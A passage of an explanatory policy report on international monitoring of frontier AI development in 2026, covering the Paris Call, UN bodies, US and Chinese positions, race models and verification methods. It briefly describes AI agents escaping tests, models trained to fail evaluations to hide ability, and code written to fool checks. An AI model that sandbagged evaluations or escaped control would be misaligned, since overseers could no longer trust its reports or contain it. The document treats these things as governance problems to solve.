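- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and build in ways to shut the models down.
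- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The repository could be useful even without enforcement, because each company now reports its own tests in its own way, and outsiders can hardly tell whether one model is more dangerous than another. But companies would presumably have a large say in what counts as sensitive, and the results that matter most for safety are often those they can most plausibly call sensitive.

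The Paris Call is not binding. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he objected to nothing in the text, but that nobody would follow it up and voluntary standards had already failed.

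Several governments attended the meeting without signing. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* names the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Global News counted Japan among the endorsers, but the lists from the French and Canadian governments do not include it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on evaluating risks but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, in effect politely declining a common system. The list of participants did not include an EU representative either, although the EU is the only authority in the group that can fine a developer under a law written for frontier AI.

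Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20 in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, which may make it a better forum than a group of willing countries, but it works by consensus, so either could block a decision.

Britain has also made arrangements with individual allies. Under a renewed partnership, Britain and Canada will exchange information on frontier capabilities and new risks, and may swap staff and coordinate evaluations. They will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial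 Intelligence* (2026) followed on November 12, and covers defence and computing power as well as AI security. Governments that already trust each other with secrets are finding it fairly easy to share information about AI, but China is not part of any of these arrangements.

### The United Nations and the safety institutes

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the leaders' call on the day of its launch. On November 23 he went further and gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue the goal.

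A UN secretary-general can propose rules but cannot impose them, and General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI monitoring are recommendations. The Security Council, which heard from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and from AI companies in September, can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

The UN has set up two bodies for AI, and neither of them monitors anyone. Governments agreed on the outline in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the participants in a Paris summit in February 2025 reaffirmed it in a statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025:

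- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research for governments without recommending policies.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

Both are confined to civilian uses of AI. The panel cannot demand documents from a company or a state, so it will know about unreleased models only what the laboratories volunteer. Guterres welcomed its first thematic brief in September and invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Despite these limits, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United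 States.

Technical cooperation has gone further in the network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Leaders launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government said at the time that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and would monitor safety incidents "where they occur". The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call's signatories want to build their common framework on the network's work.

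The United States has stayed in the network despite Trump's hostility to global governance, but China is not a member. The institutes can compare methods and run tests together, but members don't have to share what they learn about companies in their own countries. Several institutes, including the American and British ones, have access to unreleased models only because the developers agree to it.

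The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and report periodically to one another on how they do so. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway have signed it. The United States signed under President Joe Biden but has not ratified it, so it has no duties under the treaty. Even if the United States ratified it, the convention would do little to monitor frontier developers, because it leaves out national defence, covers research on unreleased systems only in limited circumstances, and provides for no inspectors.

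### The United States

The American government helped to start the international discussion that it now resists. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments including China agreed to identify shared risks and called for more transparency from frontier developers (BusinessLIVE, 2023). In February 2025, after Trump had returned to office, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement, which 58 countries had endorsed, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

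On September 22, 2026, the day after Stubb and Støre launched their call, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). His officials had said similar things for over a year. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and complained about foreign governments that burden American technology companies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

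These officials have an obvious interest, since the administration is counting on the American lead in AI for both economic growth and military strength. But they have a serious case:

- American companies own most of the technology that inspectors would want to see, so Americans would bear most of the exposure cost.
- Officials from rival states might sit on the governing board of an international body, or work on its staff.
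- American voters cannot remove an international regulator who makes a bad decision, such as blocking a model that would have sped up medical research.
- An American company that cheated might well be exposed by its own staff, a newspaper or a lawsuit. Americans have much less reason to expect that a Chinese violation would come to light.

The last point supports strong verification as much as it counts against a treaty. It would be a good reason to refuse an agreement that relied on trust, but the leaders' call asks for an institution that can "enable verification". American officials have not said what kind of verification, if any, would satisfy them. Trump has supported verification in another field. In 2025 he told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, but that proposal did not include monitoring of AI itself.

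Trump's administration does not object to government control of AI either, provided the US government exercises it. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a federal directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic said the security issue the government had raised did not justify the step. At the G7 summit that month, Macron said it was good that Washington saw the danger in frontier models, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Macron had his own interest in the matter, because French companies and agencies wanted access. The episode shows that Washington can act within days when it considers a model dangerous, and it gave other governments a reason to want an institution that the White House does not control.

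Under the Constitution, a president who favoured a treaty would still need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes if all 100 attend. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Bill Clinton signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. In 2010 the Senate approved New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 to 26, so arms control treaties can pass with support from both parties. The Democrats' victory in the midterms changes little, because only the president can submit a treaty to the Senate or complete its ratification, so the Senate will not vote on a monitoring treaty as long as Trump opposes one.

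Presidents have two ways around the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties. Congress can approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it often does for trade. A president can also make a deal alone, using existing powers, but the next president can usually abandon it just as easily. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Everything the United States has agreed with China about AI so far is at most a deal of this second kind.

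### China

China's government speaks much more warmly of global governance. Its vice-minister at the Bletchley summit said China was willing to deepen dialogue on AI safety and contribute to an international mechanism. China signed the summit's declaration and the 2025 Paris statement, the latter of which the United States refused to sign.

China has also made its own proposals. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which all countries would have an equal right to develop and use AI. The initiative supports discussion of an institution within the UN and opposes exclusive groups and barriers to technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. The action plan China published at the same time mentions testing for risks, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies.

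These proposals would help China in several ways. The UN gives Beijing a veto in the Security Council and many friendly votes in the General Assembly. A promise to share AI with developing countries wins support there and creates customers for Chinese models. A ban on "technological barriers" would apply first to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

The proposals contain little about inspection, and they emphasise national sovereignty, which a government can cite to refuse inspectors. Beijing also did not join the leaders' call, although an institution built on UN mechanisms is close to what it has been asking for. It gave no public explanation, but it may have objected to the request for verification or to the fact that European governments wrote the text.

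When Amodei called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry warned against fear-mongering and confrontation. Chinese leaders have complained for years that the United States is trying to contain their country, and they have reason to see the slowdown proposals the same way. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so if everyone slowed down or stopped at agreed limits, the United States might keep its lead. Amodei also wants to keep the chip restrictions.

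Even governments that favour cooperation have encouraged this interpretation. At the June G7 summit, Macron said that democratic countries ultimately want to stop authoritarian regimes from accessing advanced AI. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should open its data centres to a system with that purpose.

There is also a good reply to the Chinese argument, which is that a slowdown does not have to freeze the American lead. If the limit applied at a fixed level of capability, the leading companies would reach it first and the others could catch up. Chinese cities would also be as exposed as American ones to a model that escaped its developer's control. The containment argument is strongest against a package that combines limits on AI with permanent chip restrictions, and weaker against a narrower duty, such as reporting serious incidents, which would do little to stop China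 from catching up.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Senior American and Chinese officials met on September 20, 2026, and pledged further talks on AI safety. Trump received Xi four days later. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

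The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents built by an American company broke out of a test and shut down part of a Chinese power grid, Chinese commanders might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick message from Washington explaining what had happened could stop them from retaliating. Both governments would want to send and receive such messages, so this use of the channel does not depend much on trust or enforcement.

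It is much less suited to monitoring. Each side decides what to report, and neither can check what the other leaves out. If Beijing reports nothing for a year, the Americans will not know whether China had no accidents or hid them. The other side's engineers would learn the most from near misses that harmed nobody abroad, but a government has little reason to report these, especially if the report would reveal how capable an unreleased model is.

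The United States also has no federal law requiring developers to report AI incidents, so the White House can pass on only what companies volunteer, what states forward and what federal agencies find. Chinese officials have more power to demand information from their companies, but their incident rules might not cover an AI escape that damaged only foreign systems.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according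 to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

"Human control" is easy to endorse because it can mean many things. It could mean that a person approves every missile launch, that engineers can switch off a model, or that officials decide what a chatbot may write. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this to all military decisions, but it would be very hard to verify, since even an officer who has two seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is technically involved in the decision.

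Still, the Shenzhen talks show that Trump's opposition is narrower than his UN speech suggested. He refuses oversight by an international body but will discuss limits directly with Xi. A bilateral deal would cover most of the world's frontier developers, and two governments could negotiate it faster than 193. Other countries would have to live with rules they had no part in writing and rely on whatever information the two powers chose to release.

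The table compares what each main actor has said with what it has accepted. No treaty requires any of them to let outsiders monitor its frontier developers, so the last column mostly shows domestic law.

| Actor | Support in words | Support for verification | Binding step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects global control; open to "joint guardrails" with China | None for an international body; tests models with allied institutes | No federal law on frontier AI reporting; laws in California, New York and Illinois |
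| China | Backs global governance under the UN | No known offer to admit foreign inspectors | Domestic filing and incident rules |
| European Union | Commission president signed the leaders' call | Asks UN members to explore an institution that enables it | AI Act, which the Commission can enforce |
| Finland and Norway | Led the leaders' call; signed the Paris Call | Both favour a body like the nuclear inspectorate | AI Act in Finland |
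| Canada | Signed both calls | Same request as the EU; exchanges with Britain | None on frontier AI |
| France | Led the Paris Call; not on the launch list of the leaders' call | Independent evaluation and shared incident warnings | AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Plans to put AI at the forefront of the G20; on neither launch list | Offers its institute's expertise in testing | None on frontier AI |
| Japan | Attended the Paris meeting; not on the official list of signatories | Exchanges on evaluation, with each state choosing its own approach | None on monitoring frontier developers |
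| UN secretary-general | Wants a global framework within a year | Wants independent oversight | Has no power to bind states |

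## When would a state gain from letting others monitor its AI development?

A state gains from admitting monitors if its rival's restraint is worth more to it than the secrets it gives away. Arms control involves the same trade, and governments have seldom agreed to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling because two rivals could usually negotiate the outcome that arming would bring and avoid the expense. Something other than fear of secret cheating, the common explanation, must lead states to refuse, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

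Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring reveals more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. When no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer to stop.

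### A worked example

Suppose two states can either race to build more powerful AI or hold back together. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 0 if both race. A state that cheats in secret gets 16. If monitors detect the cheating, the other state starts racing again and the cheater gets 0.

Call the probability of detection *m*. A cheat can expect 16(1 − *m*), so a state does better by keeping its word if

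10 ≥ 16(1 − *m*), which means *m* ≥ 0.375.

Monitoring can therefore be far from perfect. It needs to catch only three cheats in eight.

Monitoring also exposes a state's secrets, a loss we can set at 20*m*. The loss grows with *m* because monitors who can detect more cheating also see more of everything else. An honest state and a cheat both bear this loss, so it does not affect the choice between honesty and cheating. It does affect whether a state joins, since a state that stays out gets 0 and keeps its secrets. Joining is worthwhile if 10 − 20*m* is at least 0, so *m* can be at most 0.5. Deterring cheating takes an *m* of at least 0.375, so a deal is possible between 0.375 and 0.5. If the loss is 30*m* instead, joining is worthwhile only up to *m* = 0.33, which is too little monitoring to deter cheating, so no deal is possible.

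Harsher penalties can reduce the amount of monitoring a deal needs. If a state caught cheating also suffered sanctions worth 10, monitors would need to catch only 23% of cheats, and a deal would be possible even at the higher exposure cost. Spying can also make a deal easier to reach. If intelligence services already had a 20% chance of detecting a cheat, only the detection that inspectors added would expose secrets, and a state would gain from joining at values of *m* up to 0.53 at the higher exposure cost.

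A bigger prize for cheating makes a deal harder to reach. If a state could gain 40 by cheating secretly, *m* would have to reach 0.75, and even the smaller loss from exposure would rule out a deal. AI may offer such a prize, because some governments expect the first state to build superhuman AI to dominate all the others.

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on the weapons inspections in Iraq after 1991, the arms talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein mostly obstructed visits to his palaces and his security service, where inspectors might have learned how to overthrow him, and he continued to do so after suspending his weapons programmes. The three cases cover about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they cannot show how often exposure is the deciding obstacle. The theory also treats domestic politics as largely a by-product of the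 exposure problem, which fits AI imperfectly. Trump's objection to a "globalist scheme" is about who would make the rules, and he might well keep objecting even if inspectors learned nothing.

The exposure problem is worst when the banned activity is small, quick, hard to tell from ordinary business and carried out near other secrets. AI has most of these features. The same chips can switch within a day from training a forbidden model to answering customers' questions, and one data centre may hold medical records, company secrets and military plans. But large-scale AI development uses thousands of specialised chips for months, which is hard to hide completely. Inspections should also do less harm to a country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. This favours the United States, where private companies own most of the sites, over China, although American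 laboratories also have more worth stealing.

### When states would rather race

Unlike the two states in the worked example, real governments disagree about what restraint is worth. Several researchers have built formal models to find out which beliefs would lead governments to hold back.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two self-interested states would both stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at virtually all economically relevant work. Most of the seven authors are at KU Leuven, but two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

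In their game, each state chooses once, either to pause or to race. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly but runs no risk. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing;
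- the cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, which determines how reliably a lead in capability turns into victory.

The table gives thresholds calculated from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. The game does not include monitoring, so the last column applies Coe and Vaynman's reasoning to the game.

| Outcome | What the states do | Example | What monitoring could add |
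|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals; a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times a safe win | A deal, but only if detection brings a quick response |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | Equal rivals; a catastrophe costs 1.6 to 8.9 times a safe win | Proof that the other side has paused |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Equal rivals; a catastrophe costs more than 8.9 times a safe win | Very little |
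| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader has an 88% chance if both pause or both race; a catastrophe costs 1.4 to 3.6 times a safe win | A warning for the leader, but the laggard has no reason to allow it |

Even under preemption, rival states can both gain from a mutual pause. Suppose equal rivals think a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a safe win would be good. If both pause, each can expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.275 if both race. But a state that races while the other pauses can expect 0.57, so both race and end up worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the worked example. States that could detect a breach and respond to it might avoid this outcome, but a game with only one move leaves no time to respond.

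The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, equal rivals would be willing to pause together once the harm from a catastrophe reached 0.8 times the value of a safe win, half the original threshold. Doubling the technological uncertainty has about the same effect. Lowering the assumed risk that racing causes a catastrophe from 15% to 5% raises the threshold to 2.9. The 15% figure is the authors' own estimate of a tail risk, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Aditya Sinha mistakenly called it a survey median in The New Indian Express. The authors also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states.

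Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence belongs in the Trust category. A state has a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, which is also when the risks of war and loss of control are highest. Both states should then prefer to hold back, provided each is sure the other will too.

The argument works only for leaders who believe AI could cause a catastrophe as well as give the winner an advantage. Sinha quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax". Those statements put the winner's advantage at its maximum and the harm from a catastrophe near zero, and a government with those beliefs is in Preemption. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 order that made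 developers share safety test results. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The attack on Hugging Face may have changed more minds in Washington than the summits did, though it has not yet led to a federal law.

### Would the laggard agree?

The further behind a laggard is, the harder it is to persuade to pause. Under the same assumptions, a laggard that has almost caught up will pause alongside the leader if a catastrophe would be more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, but for one that is hopelessly far behind, the threshold is about 4.2 times. Sinha uses this result to argue against Amodei, who wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its supply of chips. Sinha argues that subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting off its chips does not make it more afraid.

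He is right about the formula, but it leaves out the expense and risks of racing. A trailing state with a 0.7% chance of winning if both states pause can raise that chance to 2.9% by racing alone. In the game this is enough to make it race, but a real government might not spend hundreds of billions of dollars, or risk sanctions, for so small an improvement. Chip controls could therefore work if they left China hopelessly behind, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones.

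A laggard's hostility toward the leader also affects the risks it takes. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The leader can also compensate the laggard for holding back. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side loses something it values if the pact ends.

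For China, the obvious gain would be access to chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, suggests that the United States might be able to replace bans on exports to whole countries with narrower rules if it could verify how buyers use the chips. American chip makers would earn more, and China would have a reason to admit monitors even if it did not share Amodei's fears. But China could keep the chips after expelling the monitors, so the United States would probably want to deliver them in instalments.

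### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Through monitoring, each side also learns how far the other has got, which can backfire. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state divides its effort between safety and speed. The winner uses the technology, and the less effort it has put into safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states. The paper compares races in which neither state knows even its own capability, in which each knows only its own, and in which each knows both.

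Openness shows rivals how close they are. Those that are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, whereas those that are close cut more. A large gap reduces the pressure because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

In the extreme case, where the slightest lead guarantees victory, two very hostile states that can see each other's capability behave recklessly when their capabilities are close. With enmity at 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1, a leader that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% risk of disaster, and one only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% risk. A leader at least 0.9 ahead takes no risk. When luck matters more, openness becomes safer than secrecy. In the paper's main illustration, this happens when the chance of winning with a 0.1 lead in performance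 falls to about 65%.

They find examples of both effects in the Cold War. Secrecy made the missile race worse. The US Air Force overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, and the United States hurried to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the public Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, which led them to speed up their own satellite programme.

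Two assumptions limit how far the result applies to AI. The model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a state than losing to a total enemy, so a government that feared human extinction more than defeat would take fewer risks than the model predicts. It also assumes that the states have no agreement to keep and learn about each other's capability, whereas a treaty monitor could report only whether each side was within an agreed limit. That would avoid much of the danger, because a state could learn that its rival had complied without learning that the rival was a week behind.

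In another version of the model, the loser runs dangerous tests too. Both states then spend less on safety, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. This version fits AI better, because every frontier developer tests dangerous systems, whether or not it wins.

### Which checks give away least?

According to Baker and colleagues, a monitor must check that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and look for computing that the state has not declared. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could probably do so within five years if they made a serious effort. Proposals for monitoring range from exchanging notices to stationing inspectors in laboratories.

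**Incident notices** reveal the least. A notice that an AI agent has escaped from a test reveals a fault and perhaps something about the agent's skill, but the sender can leave out the rest. The United States and China announced a channel for such notices in September 2026. It can do little to detect cheating, because each side chooses what to report.

**Declarations of data centres** would list the sites, their owners and their power supply. Satellites can already spot large construction projects and power infrastructure, so a list of commercial sites would give a rival little new information. The list would not show what the computers were doing, and it could leave out small or hidden sites. This omission could be serious if developers can spread the training of a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which Harack and colleagues assume as a deliberately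 pessimistic starting point. No treaty requires such a list, and armed forces would be reluctant to include their own sites.

**Chip counts** are harder to evade, because a handful of factories make all the advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry that would track each chip from the factory to its data centre. Inspectors would count the chips, and cameras would monitor for removals between visits. If the factories had shipped a million chips and inspectors had found 970,000, a state could be hiding at most 30,000, unless it had a secret factory. That would still be enough for a large training run, and better algorithms would let it do more with them.

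Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, points out in its *Summary* (2026) that a verifier needs to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI can do. No international registry of chips exists. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure chips able to report their own location were at least two years away, so inspectors would have to count the chips at first.

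**Records kept by chips** could in theory allow monitoring that exposes almost none of a state's secrets. In Harack and colleagues' scheme, the hardware makes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and data it processes. Nobody can read the code or data from the fingerprint, but changing either would change the fingerprint. Later, the developer sends the code and data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the fingerprints match, run the agreed tests and release only the results, so the other state learns only whether the developer followed the rules.

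Some leading chips already have security features that could support this scheme, but no two states have built a data centre of this kind. China would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States chips designed by Huawei. Inspectors cannot fully check the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New features would also take years to spread, because data centres replace their chips gradually.

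External devices could be ready sooner. A device on the network cables could record the traffic between chips, and a power meter could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. If it accounts for only 80%, the operator would have to explain the rest. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install such devices after several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and list unsolved problems, such as how to recognise code written to fool the checks.

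*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, would use nearly all these methods together. Inspectors would watch declared sites continuously, take power and network readings, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. The draft also allows for chips that an international council could disable remotely. Such chips would strengthen enforcement but leave states much more exposed, since a hostile government that gained control of the remote shutdown system could disable another country's computers.

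**Resident inspectors** could question engineers, read internal messages and notice problems that no instrument measures, but they would also see more secrets than other kinds of monitoring would reveal. A state would reveal less to its rival if the inspectors worked for a neutral body and reported only whether the state was complying, but each state would worry that the other's spies had joined the team, as reportedly happened in Iraq. Inspectors could still miss a separate team in another building, and a state cannot easily prove that it has no such team. Harack and colleagues would not rely on inspectors alone, though they note that states could send inspectors much sooner than they could build new hardware. METR's staff at Anthropic show that the arrangement can work inside a willing company, but no state has accepted anything similar for AI from a rival.

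Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for methods that AI monitors could borrow from nuclear inspectors. Advocates of newer technology are more ambitious. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says such tools would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Both describe what the tools could do once someone has built them and tested them against attacks.

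States could combine several monitoring methods. In the worked example, monitors needed a detection rate of at least 37.5%. Two independent checks that each caught 25% of cheats would together catch about 44%. A chip registry and a programme that rewards whistleblowers might therefore deter cheating while exposing less than one very intrusive inspection would. The checks have to be independent, though. If both relied on the same list of declared sites, both would miss a data centre that was left off it.

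### Could anyone check a speed limit?

Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to monitor than a limit on chips. Unlike a count of missiles, which means the same thing to both sides, a rate of self-improvement is a change in ability over time, so monitors would need an agreed unit and two reliable measurements. They would also have to work out how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from human researchers or extra chips. A developer could hide a model's ability by training it to fail the tests. An important advance may also be an idea short enough to send by email, which monitoring power use would not detect.

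In The New Indian Express, Sinha compares the problem of monitoring AI development with that of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other states could not reliably detect them. He writes that a speed limit needs "a speedometer nobody has built". If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, good monitoring might even do harm, because it would show two hostile rivals exactly how close they were to each other in AI development.

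Among defenders of a speed limit, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, because they can follow the whole training process instead of judging it from outside. This is a good way to verify a limit within one country. Between the United States and China, each country would have to let people the other trusted into the rooms where its developers keep their most valuable secrets.

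Another answer is to limit something that monitors can observe, such as the computing power a company gives to AI systems that do research. Amodei concedes that such limits may be "gameable", since a company could find ways to get more research out of the same computing power. He wants the law to require a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one, and this looks easier to check. Monitors would need to know when the model was ready and when it first worked on its successor, and secure logs could record both. A company might still cheat by using an unfinished version during the wait.

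A moderate chance of detection may be enough to deter a state from a breach that would gain it only a few weeks' lead. But the case for a speed limit assumes that self-improving AI could advance very fast, which might make a few weeks of secret progress very valuable. The required detection rate would then be closer to the worked example's 75% than to its 37.5%, and monitors would have to raise the alarm within days.

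Timing is a further problem. Harack and colleagues estimate that states would need at least a year of serious work, and perhaps a few years, before they could verify rules on AI development at full scale. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents could be six to twelve months away. If both estimates are roughly right, the first agreement between states would have to rely on chip counts, power readings and inspectors, and states would have to accept the exposure that inspectors bring.

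## What monitoring have states accepted for other dangerous technologies?

States have let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile bases, but have refused routine visits to biology laboratories. They agree most easily to report accidents, which involves no inspectors. Treaties with verification are rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. It finds only two major ones in the rest of arms control since the Second World War. One is a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its members have since abandoned.

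### Reporting accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government told nobody abroad until April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found fallout on their shoes. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, then called for an international warning system. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, and it took effect in October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including China, Russia, the United States and four international organisations.

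A state must report the time, place and nature of an accident to the affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) if radioactive material could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety.

States could agree so quickly because the convention requires so little. It provides for no inspectors and no penalties, and it lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A government gains little by hiding a large release, because neighbouring countries would detect it anyway, but it can gain more by hiding a small one. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe measured radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to report, just as OpenAI may have had none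 in California after the attack on Hugging Face.

Disease outbreaks are harder to detect from abroad. SARS, a deadly respiratory illness, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. It had no legal duty to do so, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO members rewrote the regulations in 2005, and a state must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can also follow up news reports and other unofficial information, and ask the government concerned to explain them.

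WHO staff learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, from a notice on the website of the city's health authority. They asked the Chinese government for details on January 1 and received a reply on January 3. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before a Chinese team published its genome on January 11. The WHO could not penalise China for any delay or send investigators without its consent.

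Governments that report disease threats quickly can suffer for it. South African scientists announced the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa.

WHO members strengthened the regulations in 2024 and adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Countries cannot sign the agreement until negotiators finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens, which they had not done by August 2026, according to the UN General Assembly's *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026). Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of vaccines in return for their samples. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments and left the WHO in January 2026.

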